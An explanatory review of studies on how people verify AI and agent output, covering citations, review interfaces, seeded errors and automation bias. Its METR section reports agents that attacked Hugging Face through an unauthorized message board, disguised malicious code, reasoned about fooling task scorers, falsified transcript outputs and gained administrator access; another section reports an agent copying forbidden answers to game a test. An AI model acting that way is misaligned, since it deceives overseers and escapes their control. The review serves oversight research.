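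Explanations may also reduce how much source text people read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) found that people used the underlying evidence less often when it came with a written explanation (see the next section).

### Whether source text only makes people reject more

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more errors without getting any better at recognizing them. If showing source text only makes reviewers more suspicious, a company could get the same result by telling them to reject more often.

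The estimated rates from Irons and colleagues' study make it possible to test this with signal detection. A standard measure of how well people tell wrong answers from right ones is

d′ = z(C) − z(F),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Rejecting more answers raises both C and F and, in the standard model, leaves d′ unchanged. A d′ of 0 means that people reject right and wrong answers equally often.

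By this measure, people with the article scored about 1.97, those with passages 1.87 and those with explanations 1.83. The three groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. These calculations use group averages, so they can't rule out a modest difference in ability, but they are consistent with the study's finding that overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

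So the suspicion account explains much of the difference between source text and explanations in that study, but that doesn't mean the source text made people too suspicious. About 70% of the answers were correct. People with explanations accepted far more than that, so the explanations made them too trusting. People with the article accepted close to 70%, and people with passages accepted somewhat too few.

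The account doesn't explain why source text is better than no help. Half the claims in Si and colleagues' experiment were false, so rejecting more claims at random would improve accuracy on false claims as much as it reduced accuracy on true ones. But showing people source passages raised overall accuracy from 59% to 73%. A change in suspicion alone could produce that increase only if people without help had accepted or rejected nearly every claim.

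The same is true of the links in medical notes, because participants had to choose the right answers from a list and couldn't improve their scores by rejecting more summaries. The DeepMind results are harder to interpret. The AI could wrongly accept or wrongly reject a sentence, so rejecting more sentences would correct some of its errors and repeat others. Separate results for accurate and inaccurate sentences would settle the question, but the study doesn't report them.

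Showing passages instead of explanations can be worthwhile even if it only makes people less willing to accept answers. In Irons and colleagues' study, for every 100 answers, 30 of which were wrong, people with passages caught about 12 more errors than people with explanations, but also rejected about 10 more correct answers. This is a good trade if missing an error is worse than rechecking a correct answer.

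The tradeoff is worse when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 payment summaries are wrong, each missed error costs the company $2,000, and the clerk performs as the participants did. With passages instead of explanations, she would catch 16 errors rather than 8, but also reject 155 correct summaries rather than 19. That is about 17 extra false rejections for each extra error she catches, so the passages would save money only if the company could resolve each false rejection for less than about $120. With the full documents, she would catch about 15 errors and reject about 90 correct summaries, and the company would save money if it could resolve each false rejection for less than about $190.

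## Whether reviewers open the sources they are given

Many of the experiments in the previous section made sure that people looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues, for example, left out participants' answers about any article they had never opened. But people often don't open the sources they are given. At work, a clerk can approve a payment without clicking the link to the purchase order, and the order can't help her catch an error unless she opens it.

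### How often people look

People opened the evidence most often in Warren's experiment. Each of 208 online participants assessed eight claims with help from a language model, which gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could read two evidence documents by clicking boxes on the same screen. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

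Participants who also had a written explanation were less likely to open every document. Among those who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. But opening more documents didn't measurably help people catch errors. All three groups accepted the AI's wrong predictions at similar rates, between 32% and 39%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

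Overall, participants used the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, which gives a catch rate of about 64% and a false rejection rate of about 27%. Even this catch rate may overstate how often participants spotted errors, because the only alternative to using the prediction was "do more research". Participants could choose that whenever they felt unsure, without having to do the research.

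Several features of the experiment probably encouraged people to open the documents. They were one click away, beside the claim, so nobody had to leave the page or search a website. The written explanations referred to the documents by number. After each decision, participants had to report which information they had used, and seeing "evidence" among the options may have reminded them to read it for the next claim.

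The effect of the task's wording is harder to judge. The researchers asked participants whether to rely on the AI's prediction or do more research before releasing an assessment, so their whole job was to evaluate the AI, whereas the clerk's job is to get suppliers paid. But the researchers chose this wording to draw attention to the AI, because when they asked people in trial sessions whether each claim was true or false, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The original question might have produced even more reading.

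People open sources much less often when they have to follow links. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. Half the answers were wrong, and half came with three web links. People clicked at least one link for 22% to 28% of the answers with links, depending on whether the answer was right and whether it included an explanation.

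People differed widely in how often they clicked. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked for all four answers that had them. Those 45 people, 15% of the group, account for 57% of the answers checked. A company with an average click rate of 26% could therefore have a few reviewers who check everything and many who check nothing.

Links still made people less likely to accept wrong answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. If they influenced only the 28% who clicked, agreement among those people must have fallen by about 36 percentage points. This is plausible, since the linked pages were mostly accurate, and dozens of participants wrote that they went with the sources when these contradicted the AI. With explanations, the drop was smaller, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

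In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT and could ask it for sources. They checked sources in 30 cases and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in four of them. But they avoided its mistakes in 11 cases, and had checked the sources in seven of those.

All these participants were paid volunteers in experiments, and people may click less in everyday use. Warren cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked links only about 7% of the time, even though the questions were about health. Li and Aral (2025) point out in *Human Trust in AI Search* that only search companies can test AI search designs on real users, and that they are unlikely to publish the results.

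### What unread citations do to trust

Li and Aral ran an experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some also saw reference links, which were either valid or invalid, such as broken or invented links.

People who were given links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. Whether the links were valid made no difference to either result. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. When the researchers analyzed the nine questions separately, however, links significantly raised trust on only three.

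The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so participants didn't just ignore them. Perhaps too few people followed the invalid links to change the average, or perhaps a page that failed to load didn't discourage those who did. The experiment measured trust through ratings of qualities such as accuracy and completeness, so it doesn't show whether people would have acted on a false answer.

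Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. In some groups, the citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions. Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, but rated answers with five citations no higher than answers with one.

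The citations appeared as bare numerals, and participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it. Ding and colleagues found that they did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. This rate overstates how much participants checked, because they couldn't tell from an address alone whether the page supported the answer.

People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The two kinds of citation looked identical until someone hovered over them, so the difference probably came from the minority of cases in which people looked. When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, but this difference was not statistically significant. An irrelevant citation may therefore increase trust only if nobody looks at it, though the number of checked answers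 was small.

People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues think distrust leads people to check, but checking could also have lowered their trust. Warren similarly found that people who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more often. If distrust does lead to checking, a convincing but wrong citation can prevent the check that would reveal the error. A clerk who sees links to the invoice and the order under "invoice matches the order" may feel that someone has already compared the two.

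### Why people skip the check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies relevant to AI systems that speak for an organization, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool. It distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A reviewer can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it without finding the error.

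Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few directly measured skepticism or verification. A fall in reliance on wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that people checked more, since they may only have become more suspicious. According to the review, people trying to complete a task seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

Even academic peer reviewers skip most of the sources a paper cites. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewees focused on citations behind a paper's central claims, such as its comparison with the best existing methods. They generally assumed the other citations were sound unless they noticed a mistake. One considered checking the literature "primarily the author's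 responsibility".

When asked what made citations hard to check, 87.7% of survey respondents named lack of time, and 63.1% had trouble finding the relevant statement in the cited work. Fewer mentioned an unfamiliar subject (43.3%) or lack of access to the paper (40.4%). Under 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most reviewers.

The respondents had little guidance. Of the 188 who read a conference's reviewing instructions, only 14 remembered detailed advice on checking citations. The clerk may also have little guidance if her company tells her to "review" each recommendation without specifying which documents she has to open.

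Errors can spread when readers assume that someone else has checked a source. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 that called addiction rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. According to an analysis that Fang and colleagues cite, fewer than 20% of the citations by 2017 acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients, which is clear from the letter itself.

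### When a check is worth its cost

Skipping a check can be a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos et al. (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using tasks such as solving mazes with an AI's advice. On harder tasks, people used the AI's explanations more, and they overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only its predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. Bonuses for correct work also reduced overreliance. The researchers call overreliance, at least partly, "a strategic choice".

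A simple version of this cost-benefit account is that a reviewer should check a summary if

p × L × C > k,

where p is the error rate, L the loss from accepting a wrong summary, C the catch rate and k the cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong summary leads to a $2,000 overpayment, a check catches 75% of errors, and each check takes $10 worth of the clerk's time. If 2% of summaries are wrong, each check prevents an average of $30 in overpayments, so checking is worthwhile. If only 0.5% are wrong, each check prevents an average of $7.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is about 0.67%, or one wrong summary in 150.

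The next table shows how the result changes when errors are rare, when the clerk is in a hurry, and when she bears only a small part of the loss.

| Situation | Error rate | Loss per error | Catch rate | Average saving | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | $2,000 | 75% | $30.00 | $10 |
| Rare errors | 0.5% | $2,000 | 75% | $7.50 | $10 |
| Time pressure | 2% | $2,000 | 40% | $16.00 | $20 |
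| Clerk bears $100 of the loss | 2% | $100 | 75% | $1.50 | $10 |

Time pressure makes checking less worthwhile in two ways. Ten minutes spent on one payment delays all the others, and a hurried clerk skims, so each check catches fewer errors. In the table, the two effects together mean that a previously worthwhile check is no longer worth the delay, even though the agent makes as many errors as before.

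The last row shows a conflict of interest. The company would gain $30 from each check, but the clerk has to answer for a backlog and loses little if an overpayment goes through. A company can change this by rewarding caught errors, though the evidence on rewards is mixed. Bonuses reduced overreliance in the experiments by Vasconcelos et al., but the chance to double their pay had little effect on the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study.

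Courts and tribunals sometimes hold whoever could have prevented a loss responsible for it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, and a tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also punished lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. Such rulings give organizations and professionals a stronger reason to check AI output, but an employee may still bear little of the loss.

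Rare errors cause a further problem because the clerk has to judge the error rate from experience. At a rate of 2%, where checking is clearly worthwhile for the company, there is a 22% chance that her first 100 checks will catch no errors. At 0.5%, the chance is 69%. She could easily conclude that the agent doesn't make mistakes and stop checking.

She may also become worse at noticing errors when she does look. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The catch rate in the formula would then fall along with the error rate, and the value of a check would fall faster than either. The AI was wrong half the time in the experiments by Warren and by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, so people may open even fewer sources when they work with a reliable agent.

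The clerk doesn't have to treat all payments alike. If an error could cost $200,000, a $10 check is worthwhile even if only one summary in 10,000 is wrong, because it saves an average of $15. The peer reviewers used a similar rule when they checked the citations that mattered most to a paper. The rule works only if the reviewer can tell which claims matter before she opens the source, but an agent that omits a large liability from its summary can make a payment look routine.

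### Making checks easier

A company can make more checks worthwhile by making them cheaper. If the order opens beside the summary, with the total highlighted, a check might cost $3 instead of $10 and be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.5%. When Fang and colleagues asked the peer reviewers what tools they would like, the most common request, from 35.5% of respondents, was for one that finds the exact supporting passage.

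General warnings are even easier to provide, but they have little effect. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Describing specific situations in which an AI tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors in three kinds of task. The clerk might benefit from a note that the agent often mistakes dispatch notices for receipts, but someone would first have to study the agent's errors and then update the note whenever the agent changed.

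Software can also direct attention to suspicious quotations. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 creative professionals who edited scripts about climate change. The AI quoted from a collection of 162 documents. Both versions of the software had numbered citations that opened the source, and one also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source text. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at the right place.

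Each person hovered over citations an average of 21.35 times in the version with colors, up from 3.46 in the basic version. But 94.6% of those 21.35 hovers were over the colored underlines, which the basic version didn't have. Each person hovered over the numbered citations only about 1.2 times, fewer than in the basic version, so the sixfold increase doesn't mean that people checked six times as much.

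Opening a source is a better sign of checking, but the average number of times each person opened one rose only from 1.77 to 2.58, which was not a statistically significant increase. Ratings of trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7. The colored version also had clickable quotations and a three-dimensional map of the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of any difference came from the colors, though few people used the map.

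The colors did seem to point people toward the quotations that needed checking. Participants who used both kinds hovered over low-confidence quotations an average of 3.24 times each, compared with 0.86 for high-confidence ones. When Xu and colleagues examined all 84 quotations marked yellow or red, 79 were wrong, including 37 fabrications and 36 that the AI had attributed to the wrong source. They did not report a similar check of the 1,256 green quotations, or whether participants kept the wrong ones out of their scripts. A green underline could also make a clerk trust a quotation that is accurate but comes from last year's order.

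### Requiring a judgment first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people do some work before they see the AI's answer. In one form, which Warren attributes to a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, people have to make their own prediction before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions on decisions about nutrition and found that they could reduce overreliance on the AI.

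A reviewer needs the source to make a useful prediction about a factual claim. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, therefore built a system for food scientists that shows the retrieved evidence before the AI's answer. In an earlier study, five users who had an ordinary chat window and tables of evidence tended to fixate on the answer and trust the tables too readily.

Six people with experience in food science then tried the new system. They inspected evidence before revealing answers and traced some discrepancies back to faulty retrieval. This shows that people can work in that order, but the study didn't measure whether doing so helped them catch more errors. It also found that users could not detect missing information if the system hadn't retrieved it and they didn't already know it, a limit that applies to any display of evidence.

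Requiring reviewers to look at the data before the AI's verdict may not suit everyone. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 readers a news article, its dataset and several AI tools. Some readers began with the AI's verdict and then confirmed it by hand, some began with the data, and others used both together. Hiding the verdict at first would make little difference to readers who start with the data, but the others would have to change how they work.

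Forced checks also take time on every case, even when the AI is right. If the clerk has to fully check every payment at $10 each and only 0.5% of summaries are wrong, the company spends more than it saves. The company could require full checks only for large payments. It could also have the clerk enter the invoice and order totals before the recommendation appears. Entering them would expose the $2,000 gap with little extra work, though it wouldn't reveal that the warehouse never confirmed delivery.

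### Planting known errors

A company can mix false summaries that it has written itself, known as seeded errors, with the agent's summaries and record whether reviewers reject them. Suppose 0.5% of the agent's summaries are wrong, and the company adds 40 seeded errors to 2,000 of them. A clerk who checks them all sees about 50 errors instead of 10. If she catches 75% of them, she finds an error in about one check in 54, compared with one in 267 without the seeded errors. This gives her more reason to keep looking, especially if her manager tells her which seeded errors she missed.

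Seeding also measures her catch rate, which the company could otherwise learn only by finding her mistakes. If she rejects 30 of the 40 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. At $10 per check, reviewing the 40 extra summaries costs $400. To test her on 40 real errors, a second reviewer would have to check about 8,000 payments, which would cost at least $80,000.

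There is less evidence that planting errors makes people check more. Lee and colleagues planted errors in their study of five users, for example by swapping positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. They did this to give the users something to find, and didn't compare how often people checked with and without them.

The measured catch rate also depends on which errors the company plants. If they are all obvious mismatches between totals, a high rate doesn't show whether the clerk would notice a missing receipt or a link to an old order. She may also learn to recognize the planted errors and check everything else less carefully. The company needs a safeguard that stops payment on every planted summary, because she will approve some of them.

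## Reviewing the full record of an agent's actions

To check a claim such as "I checked with the warehouse", the clerk has to look in the agent's trace. In the few experiments on this kind of review, new interfaces generally made people faster, but there is no good evidence yet that they helped people catch more errors.

### Why a trace is harder to check than a document

A single trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, and much of it may have no bearing on the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs in which agents did tasks on websites, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Two researchers labeled each step according to whether a reviewer would need it to trace or verify the answer. The runs averaged 12 steps, of which only three counted as evidence. The rest were mostly failed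 attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation. Labeling even these short runs took about 20 hours.

A trace also mixes tool results with the agent's own account of what it did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant whose pizza order included garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

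The trace may not contain the decisive fact, because the agent never looked for it. When people in the same study asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, the agent often failed to scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. The agent's list could therefore be incomplete even if every recipe on it was right. Similarly, a trace can show the clerk that the agent opened the invoice and the order, but not that a credit note was in a folder it never opened.

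### Errors that people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, a research tool in which an agent browses the web. Users can watch the agent, steer it or review its screenshots afterward. Participants ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result.

The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts failed. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. These figures measure how well the person and the agent did together, so they don't show how often people catch an agent's errors.

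The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and showed them to 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family didn't live in Washington State. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification.

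Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain the differences. The participants' comments are more informative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make this mistake more likely because it shows that the agent visited a sensible page, but not whether it read the page correctly.

### A checklist linked to the trace

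For the final study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status remained unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to highlighted text and screenshots.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with an ordinary trace viewer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per run.

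People correctly judged 37 of 48 answers with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The study's separate averages for right and wrong answers imply that the improvement came from rejecting fewer right answers, with false rejections falling from two in 24 to none. With either interface, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%).

People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The researchers report that participants "found errors faster", but with only 13 catches per interface, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. Across all answers, the new interface saved about 12 seconds.

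The new interface's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the old interface, people who accepted a right answer rated their confidence at 5.05 out of 7 on average, and people who accepted a wrong one rated it at 3.64. A company could have used that gap to decide which approvals to recheck. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so confidence no longer distinguished good approvals from bad ones. The size of the change is uncertain because people missed only 11 errors with each interface.

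The green checks may be part of the cause. The researchers placed them according to the agent's own reasoning, so any requirement the agent mistakenly counted as met also got a check. That check repeated the agent's claim but looked to the reviewer like independent verification.

### Live pages in place of a log

HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an agent relied on for its answer. HANSEL then reopens those pages live, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant passages. In one run, the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong location and correct it on the page without setting the other filters again.

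Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary chat screen with links to sources. Both interfaces showed the agent's full list of steps. Participants had five minutes per task and had to submit the right answer, so if they noticed an error but couldn't fix it, their answer counted as wrong.

Participants took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, a statistically significant difference. Those using HANSEL finished half of these tasks without leaving it, while those using the chat screen nearly always went to an outside browser, often to repeat the agent's steps.

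When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

HANSEL also found only 86% of the pages that the researchers had labeled as evidence, and about one in six of the passages it highlighted was invalid, sometimes because the passage wasn't on the page. It can't show pages the agent never visited. A complete lack of evidence pages is still a useful warning. In one run, an agent relied on "domain knowledge" instead of a web page to name a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum.

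The pages are live, so they may have changed since the agent read them. They help a reviewer judge whether the answer is right today, but she needs a saved copy to check what the agent saw.

### Finding facts in a long run

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested whether a better display helps people understand what an agent did over 20 to 40 minutes of work. AgentGUI shows the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results separately, and has a timeline and a file viewer. Eight people each used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one run, and used an existing viewer, the Hermes Dashboard, to answer a similar number about another run. The questions covered, for example, how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

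People took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant. Without one person who scored 50%, the dashboard's average score would have been about 84%.

The questions tested whether people could find facts in the trace, with guidance on where to look, but not whether they would reject a bad result. One of the runs would have been a good test of that. The agent was supposed to write general instructions for answering medical questions, but it copied the answers to the practice questions into them, which the task forbade. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the test. A reviewer could correctly report which files this agent wrote and how long it took, and still approve its work.

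### What such small studies can show

| Study | People | Average time, old and new interface | Accuracy, old and new interface | Wrong answers handled correctly, old and new interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | 233 and 221 seconds per run | 73% and 77% | 13 of 24 and 13 of 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 168 and 130 seconds per correct answer | 75% and 82% | 17 of 28 and 19 of 28 |
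| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 145 and 90 seconds per question | 80% and 93% | Not tested |

A small study can detect a large, consistent saving in time. Each of the eight participants used both interfaces, so differences in reading speed between people mostly cancel out. Zhao and colleagues compared the result with all 256 ways of reversing the signs of the participants' time differences. The lowest p-value this test can give is 2/256, or 0.008, which requires all eight differences to be in the same direction. The p-value was that low for the questions about how the agent spent its time, so every participant answered those faster with AgentGUI.

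Measuring catch rates takes far more data, because each wrong answer is recorded only as caught or missed. If the judgments were independent, 13 catches out of 24 would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, researchers would need about 375 wrong answers per interface, or nearly 190 people at two wrong answers each. The studies therefore can't rule out a useful improvement in detection or a modest decline.

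Saving time has some value even if the catch rate stays the same. At HANSEL's speed, a reviewer could check about 29% more answers in an hour and so catch about 29% more errors. But the participants in these studies knew that their task was to check the agent's work. In ordinary work, a reviewer who feels more confident might stop checking sooner.

### Software that reads many traces

A developer may have thousands of runs to review, too many to open one by one. Docent, a tool from the AI research organization Transluce, uses language models to look for patterns across them. It can investigate, for example, why a new version of an agent scores worse than the old one. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool combines database queries with a model's reading of individual transcripts and produces a report that cites every run behind each claim.

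Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example of the procedure. A model answers the same question about each transcript, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the answers by cause. The user can inspect the instructions, inputs and outputs of every step.

Transluce distinguishes database queries, which are deterministic, from the steps in which a language model makes a judgment. This helps a reader decide what to check. She can verify a count of runs that lasted over an hour by inspecting the query, but if the count is of runs in which the agent "gave up too early", she has to read some of them and decide whether she agrees with the model's judgment.

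A link to an agent's whole run may leave a reviewer with hundreds of thousands of tokens to search. A link to the exact message is far more useful, though the reviewer still has to check that the message supports the claim. For a claim that the agent contacted the warehouse, the link should lead to the sent message and the tool's response, not to the agent's statement that it sent the message. The reviewer should also read the steps that follow, since the agent may have corrected a mistake there.

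A reviewer needs to read a random sample of the runs the model didn't flag, because links can't help her find problems it overlooked. If she reads 50 and finds no problems, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the unflagged runs have one, provided she would recognize a problem when she saw one.

### METR's review of a record too large to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a review in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board.

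The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to finish them.

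The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the company to supply the transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

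OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for runs that used the board during the incident. The investigators already had some of them. When METR repeated the test, the agents in the combined set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the board's activity. The investigators could measure these gaps only because they had a second record to compare with the transcripts.

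The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages by hand but had to rely on much of the analysis without verifying it.

The investigators found mistakes in the analysis agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described it as "isolated diagnostics", but the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it suggested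 that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out. Using a model from another developer might have reduced that risk.

Several findings depended on the raw record. Messages on the board were terse and full of invented abbreviations. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, then learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. To work out why agents had joined the attack, they combined the messages with the agents' reasoning text, which was mostly about how to fool the software that would score their tasks.

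The raw tool calls also revealed some of the falsified entries in the transcripts. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A summary that mentioned only a successful test would have hidden the mismatch. METR counted 96 tampered transcripts using an automated search, but the search missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and METR warns that more skillful tampering might not be visible in a transcript.

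The board's record has a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but it had no transcripts from those last days to check.

Readers of METR's published report can check much less than the investigators could. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 word-for-word excerpts. METR paraphrased some of the others, and outside readers can't compare those paraphrases with the original text.

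## Errors missed by professionals who had the source data

A reviewer can open the right document, look at the right number and still approve a wrong summary. Psychologists found this kind of error in simulated cockpits and control rooms long before people reviewed language models' work, and medical researchers have since found similar errors among clinicians. Most of the older experiments used students, but they are still useful because the researchers controlled which source was right and, in some cases, logged every reading that participants opened.

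### Correct gauges and a faulty adviser

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, and had to press the correct button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

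Half the students also had the monitoring aid, which announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35% of them. Only one student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

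| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 12 it missed or got wrong | 47% | About 99% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

The aid therefore made people more accurate overall, even though they handled fewer than half of its failures correctly. The contrast in the middle row is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers gave credit for any response to an event the aid missed, even a wrong one.

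On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who thought wrong instructions were more common followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Following wrong instructions correlated more strongly (0.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for part of the task.

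Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. But the volunteers were students using a basic simulator, and trained pilots might have done better.

### Reminders, partners and training

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked with a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither measure significantly affected how many errors people made.

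The students also received one of three kinds of training. Those who learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group learned about people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the two kinds of error it causes and how to prevent them. This group followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others, but still caught only about 57% of the wrong instructions. The training didn't reduce the number of missed events.

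Skitka then tested whether people simply prefer a computer's advice to a gauge's reading. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine plane, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the first was normal and the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the case, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport.

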